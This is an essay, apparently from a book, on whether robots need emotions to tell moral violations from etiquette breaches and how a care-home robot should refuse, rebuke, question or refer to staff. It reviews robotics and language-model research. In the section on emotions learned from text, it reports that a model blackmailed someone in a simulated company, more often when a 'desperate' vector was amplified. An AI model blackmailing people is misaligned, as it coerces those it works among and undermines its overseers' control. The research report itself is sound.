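Language models may have picked up something like emotions by accident, but some engineers have set out to build them into robots. Giving a robot emotions can mean several things. The robot could have internal states that serve some of the functions emotions serve in people, such as steering it away from whatever went badly last time. It could show outward signs of emotion, such as frowning and sighing. Or it could actually feel guilt and anger. A care robot could frown at a thief without having any internal state that resembles anger, and it could have such a state without feeling anything.

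Simulated "guilt" or "anger" could help a robot tell a theft from a breach of etiquette, such as using someone's first name, if the signal helps detect moral violations as a smoke alarm detects fires. But if the robot produces the signal only after judging that an act is a moral violation, the signal can't help it make that judgment.

### From a low battery to a resident's cry

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016), in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, propose something like an alarm. They want a robot to learn right and wrong from its own experience instead of following rules that somebody else wrote. Their paper is a plan and not a report on a working robot, and it lists seven competences:

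1. **Bodily values.** The robot has internal variables that it needs to keep in order, and simulated hormones, so some things are good or bad for the robot itself.
2. **Development.** It takes on values gradually by living among people, roughly as a child does.
3. **Social emotions.** It can expect other people's reactions. Shame, for example, is the expectation of contempt or ridicule, and pride is the expectation of praise.
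4. **Learning by observation.** It learns from what other people do to each other as well as from what it does.
5. **Causal perception.** It works out from people's movements who caused what.
6. **Learning consequences.** It remembers what each action led to, so it can start from an outcome it wants and look for an action that would produce it.
7. **Understanding goals.** It infers what someone is trying to do, and so whether stepping in would help or hinder.

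The emotions themselves are simple. The robot feels "hope" when it expects something good and "fear" when it expects something bad. "Relief" and "frustration" follow when the expected event doesn't happen. Its overall state has a single value:

V = hope − fear + relief − frustration

After an event, the robot's reaction is the value of what happened minus the value of what it expected. For example, if it expected to please a resident (+2) but she winced (−3), its reaction is −5. Balkenius and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning algorithms use a similar quantity to determine which actions to repeat.

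The main example is a robot that watches one person hit another. The robot treats the victim's cry as a bad event and lowers the value it assigns to hitting, as it would if it had hit someone itself. It identifies the attacker as the cause from the movements, and may come to expect more trouble from him. The next time he raises his fist, the robot can predict the cry and search its memory for an action that would prevent it.

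The argument is weakest where it moves from the robot's own needs to its response to a victim's cry, because somebody else's pain doesn't drain the robot's battery. Balkenius and colleagues suggest that the robot could model people as like itself and mirror their reactions, and that it could treat those reactions directly as rewards and punishments. Engineers could reasonably build either, but they would then have decided that people's distress should matter to the robot, and its need for power would explain very little of why it does.

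Even with that step in place, a signal based on distress would work better in the hitting example than in the care home. A resident who is out of the room when a visitor takes cash from her purse doesn't find out until the next day, when the robot would have trouble connecting her distress with the visitor. But she winces as soon as a stranger calls her Margaret. A robot that learned from such reactions might learn that using first names is bad long before it learned that theft is.

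The value V also doesn't contain information about what the director can permit. People may show contempt for a thief and for a man with terrible table manners, so the robot's "shame" would cover both. The robot could use its knowledge of consequences to predict whether the resident would still mind being called by her first name if the custom changed. But then it would be distinguishing moral violations from breaches of etiquette by reasoning about customs, and the emotion would only have drawn its attention to the incident.

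Balkenius and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their robot would struggle to learn that raising a flag upside down is considered terrible in some communities. It is hard to see who is responsible or to gauge people's reactions to a flag. They consider such norms too sophisticated for a first system and expect that language would help. Much of etiquette is symbolic, like the flag norm.

### A variable called guilt

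The roboticist Ronald Arkin has implemented a simpler emotion, guilt, originally for military robots. His design has two parts. The first, which Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, is an "ethical governor" that checks each lethal action before the robot carries it out. It applies prohibitions that people have written in advance from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacking targets near a cultural landmark. The second part, the "ethical adaptor", responds after something has gone wrong. According to Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots*, the robot's guilt rises when an attack causes unexpectedly high damage. The adaptor then makes the robot's later behavior more restrained, so that it is less likely to cause such damage again. Arkin's team has shown the adaptor working in simulation.

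Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, explain how the adaptor computes the strength of an emotion, in a project that includes helping older adults to sort pills. They give the formula for empathy, using the methods they had developed for guilt:

E = a(β − θ)

Here β is the situation's power to induce the emotion, which depends on several weighted components, and θ is the robot's threshold. The factor a runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much the situation calls for an emotional response. Suppose a is 0.5 and the threshold is 2. If the robot spills hot tea on a resident and β is 8, its guilt is 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3. If it calls a whole table of residents by their first names, and they mind enough, β could again be 8, and its guilt would also be 3.

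An engineer could prevent this by giving bad manners a lower β, or by sending them to a separate variable for embarrassment. Either way, the robot would need to identify which incidents were bad manners. The model's inputs include appraisals of the norms involved, and Arkin and colleagues adopt Haidt's definition of guilt as an emotion "caused by the violation of moral rules and imperatives". A robot can't apply that definition until it can tell which rules are moral, so this kind of guilt can only signal violations the robot has already identified as moral.

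The military version is closer to an alarm, since a robot can measure damage without knowing any ethics. But it would miss a lot in a care home. Reading a resident's diary does no measurable damage. Damage that the robot had correctly predicted would not raise the guilt variable, so designers would have to rely on the governor to prevent it. Because guilt concerns the robot's own conduct, the variable would also stay at zero while a visitor emptied the purse. The adaptor is better suited to making a robot more careful after its own mistakes.

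*Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* describes Arkin's design as autonomous but not morally autonomous, and argues that moral emotions need a motivational component to ground them. Balkenius and colleagues' bodily values are one attempt to supply that component, but neither their design nor Arkin's gives the robot a way to recognize a convention.

### Emotions learned from text

Language models have emotion-like states that nobody had to design. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for them in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, including "guilty", "resentful", "embarrassed" and "disgusted". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion, without using the word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each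 emotion's stories, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vector for each emotion is a pattern of activity characteristic of it.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that he felt great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams and left the rest of the cheerful message unchanged, the "terrified" vector became more active.

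The vectors also affect what the model prefers. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and turned its choices into ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Then they added an emotion vector to the model's internal activity while it read about some of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

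The vectors also affect misconduct. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) cites an experiment set in a simulated company where the model could blackmail someone. It did so 22 percent of the time normally and 72 percent of the time when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm". When they did the reverse, the blackmail stopped.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions", a label critics have disputed on two grounds. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. A story about a man who faces arrest and has lost his job and his wife may never use the word "desperate", but it contains many words that often appear near "desperate" in other texts. Simple word vectors, which record only such associations, can identify the emotion in similar texts about as well after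 researchers remove the emotion words as before. So identifying an emotion from a model's activity doesn't show that the model has a concept of that emotion. This objection doesn't apply to the blackmail result, which depends on what happens when researchers change the activity.

Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors influence behavior but think emotions do more than that. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a whole episode. They see no such reorganization in Claude, where an emotion vector shifts the output much as any other feature of the context would. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and that the same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in stories. Goldenberg and Gross's other objection is less convincing. They say that human emotions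 have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent vector for fear probably represents only the concept of fear. But they also say that a model's emotions needn't take any particular physical form, so it is hard to see why their signatures would have to vary as much as those in a brain.

For the care robot, it matters more whether these vectors help a model classify violations. Two examples from records of Claude's training suggest that they might. The "angry" vector was active when the model refused to help design features that would exploit children, and the "frustrated" vector was active when a program on the screen didn't respond properly. This looks like a distinction between a wrong and a nuisance, but the model may have recognized the exploitation first and activated "angry" as a result. Suppressing such vectors would help show whether the classification depends on them, but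 the experiments Sofroniew and colleagues describe concern preferences and misconduct instead.

Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, describes distinctions that a sufficiently rich set of emotion representations would have to capture. Embarrassment requires an audience, while guilt doesn't. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, and indignation to the violation of a norm. A model that represented these differences would have some of what it needs to sort the four incidents. But Zare also points out that an emotion has no direct equivalent of a belief's accuracy. It can only be appropriate or inappropriate, by a standard that has to come from somewhere else. If a model's "guilty" vector became active after somebody used a first name, an engineer still couldn't tell whether guilt was fitting, which is the test in Gibbard's formula.

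Emotion can also make a model's moral judgments worse. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of moral situations and asked models how acceptable the conduct was. Positive emotions generally made the models more lenient and negative ones made them harsher, reversing as many as 20 percent of verdicts. Remorse, although a negative emotion, made the models more lenient. More capable models were less susceptible, and people didn't show these systematic shifts. A robot with this weakness might excuse a theft because it happened at a cheerful party.

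### Looking upset

A designer might concentrate on how the robot appears rather than on its internal states. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh defended a version of this idea in 2010. He argued that if morality depends on emotions, a robot that merely follows rules would be "psychopathic", and dangerous because it would not be a full moral agent. Today's robots don't meet the usual conditions for having emotions, and it is unclear how anyone could show that a future robot did. But people can't inspect each other's feelings either, and human morality also relies on how others appear. Coeckelbergh concluded that robots might one day become "quasi-moral" by learning to appear to have emotions and to be fully moral.

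The second half of this argument doesn't solve the problem raised in the first. If a rule-following robot is dangerous because it lacks emotions, a worried expression won't make it safer, just as charm doesn't make a human psychopath safer. The evidence that psychopaths can't tell moral from conventional violations is also weak. Coeckelbergh is more persuasive on how people come to accept one another as moral. Still, when a nurse looks guilty about a mistake, her colleagues have some reason to expect that she will be more careful tomorrow. A robot's guilty look gives them the same reason only if an engineer has connected it to something like Arkin's adaptor.

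Such robots are open to the charge of deception, since a resident who hears one sigh may believe that it is sad. Arkin, who favors artificial emotions, concedes that they deliberately encourage people to become attached to machines, and that critics believe this detaches people from reality. Damiano and Dumouchel (2020) reply in *Emotions in Relation* that the charge of deception wrongly assumes emotion is something private that a person has and a robot only pretends to have. They prefer to ask whether people and robots can coordinate through emotional expressions, each adjusting to the other. Researchers can test this, and they can judge the ethics of each kind of robot by how it affects the people who live with it.

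This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban all emotional robots, but it helps less with particular cases. If a resident cancels an outing with her daughter because she thinks the robot would be lonely, she is acting on a false belief, however smoothly she and the robot coordinate. Damiano and Dumouchel could count this as one of the bad cases, but it is surely bad partly because her belief is false.

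In *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, Díaz and Blatter ask when anyone should respond to an emotional expression. They start from the widely held view that such expressions make appeals as well as revealing feelings. Crying is an appeal for help, and shouting is a warning to back off. Díaz and Blatter argue that an emotion's being genuine is neither sufficient nor necessary for us to have reason to respond. A child who throws a tantrum because he wants candy for dinner is genuinely angry, but his parents still shouldn't give him any. And if a robot were programmed to frown and then attack the nearest person, anyone who saw it frown should back off, whether or not it was angry.

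In the second case, the frown matters because it reliably goes with an attack. Díaz and Blatter look for features that usually accompany an emotion, such as a tendency to act, an evaluation of the situation or an underlying goal, and ask whether each one gives people a reason to respond. Current technology could produce some of these features. Díaz and Blatter add that an intention to manipulate may count against responding.

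By their argument, the care robot could use expressions honestly. If it looks stern only when it has judged that someone is being wronged and is about to call a member of staff, a visitor with his hand in a purse has good reason to stop. He would be responding to the judgment and the likely call, without needing to believe that the robot feels anything. But if the robot looked equally stern about the ugly poster, people would soon learn nothing from its expression. The robot has to tell the two cases apart before it chooses an expression, because the expression can only communicate that classification.

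### Anger without feeling

Perhaps a machine could have a real emotion without feeling it. In *Can machines have emotions?*, Vaidya (2024) attacks what he calls the naïve argument, that machines can't have emotions because emotions require feelings and machines can't feel. He disputes the claim that emotions require feelings, and his main example is anger.

In people, anger usually involves a feeling, changes in the body and a judgment that somebody has done wrong. Vaidya argues that only the judgment is essential, because people can lose the other two and still be angry. For example, people who practice meditation or breathing exercises can slow their hearts and calm the feeling while still judging that someone wronged them. On his view, a machine with general intelligence could also be angry if it could judge that somebody had done wrong, even if its hardware contained no living matter.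 He doesn't extend this to every emotion, since he thinks that rage, for instance, essentially involves a feeling.

One objection is that the meditator's anger is replaced by a series of different angers as his feelings and body change. Vaidya answers that this would create a new kind of anger with every drop in heart rate, even when the person noticed no difference. A critic can avoid that problem by saying that anger comes in degrees and ends when the feeling does. Carlos, Vaidya's example of an expert, only "almost" reaches the point of feeling nothing. Vaidya accepts that his view allows anger without any feeling, and considers this a strength because the person keeps a reason to act and may act on it later. But a belief could provide that reason by itself. The staff member who calmly reads about the theft in a logbook has good reason to report it, and few people would call her angry.

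Vaidya's view also has an awkward consequence for fear. If someone is terrified on a bridge she knows is safe, he has to say that she has only the feelings that usually go with fear, not the emotion itself. Goldenberg and Gross would reject his view for another reason. They agree that emotion doesn't require conscious feeling, but a judgment that left the rest of a machine's processing unchanged would lack what they regard as a core function of emotion.

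Even if Vaidya is right, anger of this kind would not help the care robot with its first task. He quotes the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that anger requires believing that someone willingly did significant damage to me or to someone close to me, and that punishing him would be right. A robot that believed this about the visitor with the cash would already have classified the theft as a moral violation.

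Felt emotion might be different, since a feeling can come before any judgment, as it seems to when a staff member gets angry on seeing a hand in a purse. It would also bring the familiar errors, such as disgust at a harmless diner. Nobody knows how to build a robot that feels, or how to confirm that one does. Experiments that manipulate emotion vectors in language models don't settle the matter, because they address only what a state does, which Zare separates from what it is like to have it. Sofroniew and colleagues leave open whether a model can have experiences. They measured how much more often Claude resorted to blackmail when they strengthened the "desperate" vector, and Claude could have produced the same figures whether or not it felt desperate.

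## Responding to a violation in human-robot interaction

Once the care robot has classified an incident, it has to decide how to respond. A norm violation response is what a robot says or does when it sees a norm broken or is told to break one. If the robot announces to the whole lounge that a visitor has wronged Margaret by using her first name, it humiliates him for a small slip. If it sees him take her cash and remarks that guests here usually leave purses alone, it treats theft as bad manners, and anyone listening might conclude that the home doesn't take theft very seriously.

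That second mistake matters more because some experiments suggest that what a robot says can change what people consider permissible, even when the change is accidental.

### Asking "which one?"

A robot that takes spoken orders often has to ask what the speaker meant, such as which cup to bring when there are two. Engineers have usually made robots ask as soon as they detect an ambiguity, before any other software checks whether the order is acceptable. In 2019, Jackson and Williams pointed out a problem with this when the order is immoral, in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*. If somebody tells such a robot to punch Sean and it knows two people of that name, it asks which Sean they mean. The question implies that the robot is willing to punch one of them, even if it would refuse to punch either.

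To test the effect, they showed people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory where a computer was running a colleague's experiment. Participants rated how permissible it would be for the robot to knock over one of the computers, and how permissible the robot would think it. In the next video, some participants saw a man tell Pepper to knock over the computer, and Pepper asked whether he meant the one on the left or the one on the right. The others saw the same exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then answered both questions again. Pepper's question about which computer to knock over made participants think the robot was more willing to do it, and made them consider the act more permissible themselves.

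The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation explains the first effect. Listeners assume that people ask only for information they need, and a robot that was going to refuse wouldn't need to know which computer. The change in participants' own views is more surprising. Jackson and Williams suggest that people treat a talking robot somewhat like a member of their community, whose attitudes help set the community's norms. Their claim covers only the situation in the videos, and ratings collected minutes later can't show whether anyone would behave differently the next day.

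Jackson and Williams (2020), in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, published an algorithm that fixes the problem by checking each possible meaning before the robot speaks:

1. The robot lists everything the speaker could have meant.
2. It simulates carrying out each possibility in a copy of its model of the world. It rejects any that would require a forbidden action, lead to a forbidden state or be beyond its abilities.
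3. If it has rejected them all, it refuses and gives the reason for each.
4. If exactly one remains, it says that it assumes the speaker meant this one, and does it.
5. If several remain, it asks which of those the speaker meant and leaves out the rest.

Suppose a visitor says "Bring me the purse" when her own purse and a resident's are both on the table. The robot would say it assumes she means her own, and bring it. This response is quick and gives her the benefit of the doubt. But the algorithm depends on the robot's list of forbidden actions. If the list included taking anything from a resident's purse, the robot would refuse to help the niece whose aunt had asked her to fetch grocery money.

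Eighty people took part in a test of the algorithm. In the video, an office worker alone with Pepper tells it to steal the cash box, but there are two boxes. One version of Pepper asks whether to steal the green one or the red one. The other, which uses the new algorithm, says it can't steal either one because stealing is forbidden. Participants who saw the refusal rated Pepper as more intelligent and its reply as more appropriate. They also thought it less permissible for the robot to steal the box, and were more inclined to think the robot would agree.

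The evidence for these last two effects differs greatly in strength. Pepper's words clearly changed what participants thought the robot believed (Bayes factor about 12,900) and probably changed what they believed themselves (Bayes factor 19). A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Nobody rated the theft before watching, so the refusal may have strengthened the norm against stealing, or the question may have weakened it.

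### Refusing a command and giving the reason

A robot can have several grounds for saying no. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, list five things a robot should check before it accepts an order:

- whether it knows how to do the task
- whether it is physically able to
- whether it can do it now, given its other goals
- whether its role obliges it to obey this person
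- whether the act would violate a norm

In one example, a contractor asks a robot for one more plank for the floor, and the robot rips a board off the neighbor's fence. The robot had the knowledge, strength and time to do the task, and it was right to obey the contractor, but it failed to notice that the board belonged to somebody else.

People seem to listen when a robot objects. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small humanoid robot, a Nao, to knock over towers of soda cans. The robot had just finished building the red tower, and when participants told it to knock that one over, it protested and eventually acted distressed. Nearly everyone who still had other towers standing sent the robot to a different one. Between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot had run out of refusals. However, participants lost nothing by sparing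 a tower, and a visitor who wants the cash would have more reason to insist.

If the robot has more than one reason to refuse, it has to choose which to give. Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, showed 97 Americans videos in which someone tells a Nao robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto Gabbie, who is asleep. The cup was empty or contained water or hot coffee. Participants knew that pushing the cup would be fairly hard for the robot and throwing it nearly impossible. They judged three such requests each and chose the best of four refusals to every one.

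| Reason the robot gave | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |
| None | 20 |

Participants wanted to hear the moral reason 89 percent of the time, and their choices hardly changed with the contents of the cup or the difficulty of the task. They split almost evenly over whether the robot should also mention its limitations. Some thought mentioning them would discourage further requests, while others thought it weakened the moral point. The study offers less evidence about minor breaches of etiquette, since even throwing an empty cup at a sleeping woman is quite rude, and participants gave the empty-cup requests an average wrongness rating of 4.7 out of 7.

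The care robot should therefore not tell a visitor that it can't fetch cash from a resident's purse because the shelf is too high. This might be true, but he could conclude that the robot would help if he moved the purse.

Even a moral reason can mislead. In *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, Wen, Han and Williams had 120 people watch robots refuse requests in four settings. The robots either gave no reason or mentioned the situation, their role, or both. Participants generally trusted them least when they gave no reason. In one setting, a student taking an exam asked a robot teacher for an answer. Participants considered the robot less reliable and capable when it said only that a good teacher shouldn't give students answers than when it mentioned the exam. Wen and colleagues suspect the first reply implies that someone other than the student's teacher could have given the answer.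 But when someone asked a robot to give its supervisor an order, mentioning the roles worked better than mentioning only that they were at work, which explained very little.

The reason the robot gives should reflect how it has classified the act. If it refuses to open the purse because "a good care robot doesn't do that", it leaves open whether a visitor may. It would be better to say that the money belongs to the resident and she hasn't agreed, so the visitor also learns that her consent would change the answer. If a visitor asks it to call Margaret by her first name, it can say that this home uses surnames, so he knows to take any objection to the director.

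### How politely to refuse

Even a well-chosen reason can sound too harsh or too mild. A response is proportional when its harshness matches the severity of the violation. Researchers often measure harshness by how much a response threatens a person's "face," a concept from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. Face is the public image a person wants to keep, including her wish for others' approval and her wish not to be imposed on. A refusal threatens both because it expresses disapproval and gets in the way of what she wanted.

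Briggs and colleagues report a test with 58 participants. Pepper is teaching two people the board game Battleship, and one of them leaves the room. The other asks Pepper either to give him a hint about how to win or to check whether there is money in the absent player's wallet. Pepper either mildly asks whether he is sure he should be asking or rebukes him, saying that he shouldn't ask and that it's wrong. Every participant saw all four combinations of request and reply.

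Participants thought Pepper was too harsh when it rebuked the player for wanting a hint, and not harsh enough when it answered the request about the wallet with a mild question, though the evidence for the second finding was weaker. Pepper clearly became less likeable in only one of the four combinations, when it rebuked the player over the hint. Briggs and colleagues infer that a robot unsure how to respond may do better to err toward mildness. This is reasonable advice for keeping a robot popular, but likeability is a poor measure of the harm done by being too mild about theft, because most of that harm falls on the victim.

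In *We Don't Ask Such Things*, Mott, Smith and colleagues examined politeness in more detail. They repeated a 2024 laboratory experiment online, with 200 participants instead of the original 31. In their story, Sam leaves the room during a joint task, and Riley makes an improper request to the team's robot. Riley might want to tamper with the codes that determine their pay, cheat on the task, bully Sam or play a prank. The robot replied in one of four styles, which participants rated from 1 to 7.

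| Style of reply | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal and deferential | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar, as one friend to another | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Hinting | 4.05 | 5.14 |

People often soften criticism with familiarity or hints, but participants disliked both from a robot. One complained that the robot never gave a yes or a no. Mott and colleagues recommend "bounded proportionality", in which a robot varies its harshness with the severity of the violation but always speaks directly. They advise bluntness for violations with material consequences and formal politeness for social violations with emotional consequences.

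The data support direct speech much better than they support using a different style for each kind of violation. There was evidence against the best style changing from one request to another, both for effectiveness and for how well the reply matched the request. Participants found the formal style the most appropriate overall, even though they rated it as more polite than Riley deserved. A designer who wanted a single default could reasonably choose direct, formal speech.

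The division between material and social violations also differs from the one between morality and convention. Mott and colleagues describe bullying Sam as a breach of social etiquette, but it harms Sam, and participants judged it as wrong as cheating on the task. A care robot that classified cruelty as a social matter because nobody lost money would repeat a mistake that Turiel's task was designed to detect.

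### Appealing to a rule or to a role

A robot can also remind people of a norm before they break it. It might cite a rule ("you are obliged to do this") or a role ("a good visitor does this"). Appeals to roles draw on Confucian ethics, in which people become good by living up to their relationships with others and reflecting on them. In *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication*, Wen, Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of reminder in four experiments with 316 participants in total.

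The participants were online workers, and the norm was that they should do paid work carefully. A Nao robot on video asked them to count every "a", "an" and "the" in a passage from an 1847 book about trades. Before a second passage, it reminded some that they were obligated to provide high-quality data if they accepted payment. It told others that a good paid research participant helps researchers by providing such data. It only thanked the rest and told them to continue. The experiments differed in when participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to doing paid work well.

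| Experiment | Participants | Questionnaire | Effect of the reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | At the start, and between the reminder and the second passage | None found |
| 2 | 48 | At the start, and after the second passage | Attitudes improved most after the role reminder |
| 3 | 108 | After the second passage | None found |
| 4 | 105 | Between the reminder and the second passage | Accuracy improved most after the role reminder |

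Wen and colleagues expected the appeal to a rule to work better in such a short encounter, but it never did. They think the questionnaire in the fourth experiment made people reflect on their role just before performing it. In the second experiment, people could practice the role before reporting their attitudes. Both explanations fit the Confucian idea that moral growth takes reflection and practice. But they tested for 16 effects across the four experiments and found only two, one with a Bayes factor of only about 3. They acknowledge that some of their findings may be false positives.

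In three other studies, by De Visser, Tossell and colleagues, a robot gave people moral advice just before they chose whether to cheat. The researchers did not find the advice effective, whether it appealed to a rule, the person's identity or a role. On this evidence, the care home shouldn't rely on the robot's reminders to keep visitors honest, however it phrases them.

### A formula for rebukes

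In most of these experiments, somebody asks the robot to do something wrong. The care robot will also see people do wrong without involving it, and then it has to decide whether to speak at all. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a mathematical model of this decision, which they call naive and use mainly to expose its difficulties. It gives each possible remark A a utility, the sum of a moral part and a social part:

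U_A = U_MA + U_SA

U_MA = Σ (|S_a − S_i| − |S_a − S_c|)

U_SA = −Σ I(O_i, v) × F(v, A)

Both sums run over all the observers, including the violator. The variables are:

- **S_a**, the actual severity of the violation
- **S_i**, how severe observer i thinks it is
- **S_c**, the severity that the robot's remark conveys
- **I(O_i, v)**, how much the violator v cares about his image in the eyes of observer O_i
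- **F(v, A)**, how much the remark threatens the violator's face

The moral part rewards the robot for correcting people's mistakes about severity. The social part subtracts the embarrassment, which grows with the audience. A second version also subtracts β|S_a − S_c| for each observer, where β is a penalty for misrepresenting the severity. β might be higher for a robot teacher than for a robot tour guide.

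In this illustrative example of the model, severity runs from 0 to 10 and β is 0. The only observers are a visitor and a resident, and I is 0.5 for both. The robot can give a gentle reminder, which conveys a severity of 2 and has a face threat of 1, or a stern rebuke, which conveys a severity of 9 and has a face threat of 5. Using a first name has a severity of 2, but the visitor rates it 0 and the resident rates it 4. Taking the cash has a severity of 9, which the resident knows, but the visitor considers it borrowing and rates it 3.

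| Response | Using the first name | Taking the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle reminder | 4 − 1 = 3 | −8 − 1 = −9 |
| Stern rebuke | −10 − 5 = −15 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 |

The model recommends a reminder about the name and a rebuke for the theft, as most people would. But suppose another resident walks in who also knows how serious theft is. She has no mistaken belief for the rebuke to correct, so her presence adds nothing to the moral part of its score. The visitor would be embarrassed in front of her too, though, which lowers the total score from 1 to −1.5. The model now recommends that the robot say nothing about the theft.

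This happens because the model assigns value to correcting beliefs but none to getting the money back. Wen and Williams recognize that the victim needs separate treatment, since speaking up may reduce the harm to her. They add that she may not want a robot to speak for her, because this could make her look incompetent and take away her chance to defend herself. That seems especially likely in a care home, where others already make many decisions for residents.

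Correcting the violator may matter more than correcting bystanders. When a robot corrects someone for using a first name, a bystander who has been doing the same all week may be embarrassed too. Embarrassment probably doesn't grow in proportion to the audience, since the difference between 102 and 112 onlookers feels smaller than that between two and twelve. Some embarrassment may be good, because it can comfort the victim or, on a Confucian view, help the violator develop a sense of shame. But a robot that gave much weight to this benefit might look for opportunities to shame people in public.

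The model also assumes the robot knows the actual severity. A robot that mistook the niece for a thief would enter 9 for S_a and, following the formula, sternly rebuke an innocent woman. Because the formula deals only with severity, it can help the robot choose its tone but not decide whether to cite the owner's rights or the custom of the house.

### Rebuke, ignore or ask

Briggs and colleagues advise an uncertain robot to temper its response, look for more evidence or ask a question. Decision theory can help it choose. Suppose the robot has seen an ambiguous incident and an angry bystander, and puts the probability that the violation is moral at 0.43, as in the earlier example. All the costs here are illustrative. A wrongful rebuke costs 3, ignoring a moral violation costs 10, and asking a question costs 1 whatever the answer. A deserved rebuke costs nothing, and neither does ignoring something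 minor. The expected costs are:

- Rebuke: 0.57 × 3 ≈ 1.7
- Ignore: 0.43 × 10 = 4.3
- Ask: 1

The robot should ask. No moral violation has probably occurred, but saying nothing is still the worst option because missing a real one would cause such a large loss. With these losses, the robot should ignore an incident only if the probability of a moral violation is below 10 percent and rebuke someone only if it is above 67 percent. The next table applies the same losses to the other probabilities from that example.

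| What the robot observed | Probability | Rebuke | Ignore | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calm bystander | 0.11 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 1 |
| No bystander | 0.20 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1 |
| One angry bystander | 0.43 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Three angry bystanders, counted as independent | 0.87 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 1 |

The last row comes from the example of the residents who glare at a gay couple. If the robot relied on the calculation alone, it would wrongly rebuke the couple. Before rebuking anyone, the robot should be able to say who has been harmed or wronged.

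The answer also depends on the loss assigned to each outcome. A public accusation of theft could ruin a visitor's relationship with his mother, so a loss of 3 for a wrongful accusation may be far too low. If the loss were 12, the robot would need to be about 92 percent sure before accusing anyone. The loss assigned to asking may also be too low, because the example assumes that people answer truthfully. If more than about 17 percent of real wrongdoers could avoid blame by lying, the expected loss from asking would rise above 1.7, and a rebuke would be the better choice. The robot could avoid much of this problem if it can check the answer with the purse's owner.

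How the robot words its question also matters. "Did Mrs. Alvarez ask you to get something from her purse?" is about consent, and the niece can simply say yes, whereas "Which purse do you want?" is about how to carry out the act and implies that the robot would help.

Even a neutral question is sometimes unsafe. If a visitor is about to inject a resident from the wrong medicine tray, the robot should tell him to stop before it asks anything. If a resident is frightened of her son and the robot asks her in front of him whether he had permission to take her money, she may have to lie, and he may punish her later because the robot suspected him. The robot should wait until he has gone to ask her, or fetch someone who knows them both.

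### Leaving the judgment to a person

It makes sense for a robot to fetch a member of staff when its own judgment is poor. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that people should make certain decisions even if a machine's judgment is good. She imagines AI systems that reason reliably about morality and act for moral reasons but have no conscious experience. Semler has also argued that moral agency doesn't require consciousness, so she can't object that such systems would be incompetent.

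Semler instead argues that these systems differ from people in moral status and don't feel emotions, and that these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships or responsibility. For example, someone may have to tell an elderly woman that her son seems to be stealing from her. A nurse who has known her for years can share some of her distress. If the nurse is wrong, she can feel remorse, and the family can hold her responsible in a way that would make little sense with a robot. By this reasoning, the home might let the robot remind visitors to use surnames but leave accusations of theft to the staff.

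One drawback of this arrangement is delay. Suppose that calling a nurse adds a loss of 0.5 in staff time, and that 20 percent of the time she arrives too late to do anything about a real violation. With the earlier figures, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.2 × 10, or about 1.4, which is better than a rebuke but worse than a question. If she were late only 5 percent of the time, the expected loss would fall to about 0.7, and calling her would be the best option. When waiting is dangerous, the robot can tell the visitor not to give the injection until a nurse has checked it, without deciding whether he has done anything wrong.

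The other drawback is the loss of privacy, because a robot can't refer an incident to someone without telling her what it saw. When Mott and colleagues asked participants what else they would want to know about the robot in a real workplace, about 20 of the 200 raised questions about data and surveillance. One asked whether it would report inappropriate behavior to anyone else. Others worried about the power it might give managers over workers. Mott and colleagues warn that the perception and memory a robot needs to respond to violations could do harm, and that this risk may sometimes outweigh the benefits. Wen and Williams also worry about robots becoming tools for "norm policing".

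At a probability of 0.43, 57 of every 100 people the robot reported would have done nothing morally wrong. The home could limit the harm by having the robot report only suspected moral violations, to one named member of staff, and delete each record once that person has dealt with it. The home would have no reason to record breaches of etiquette, such as visitors using first names. Residents and visitors should also know what the robot records and who can see the records, since many would behave differently in the lounge if they thought the robot was reporting on them.
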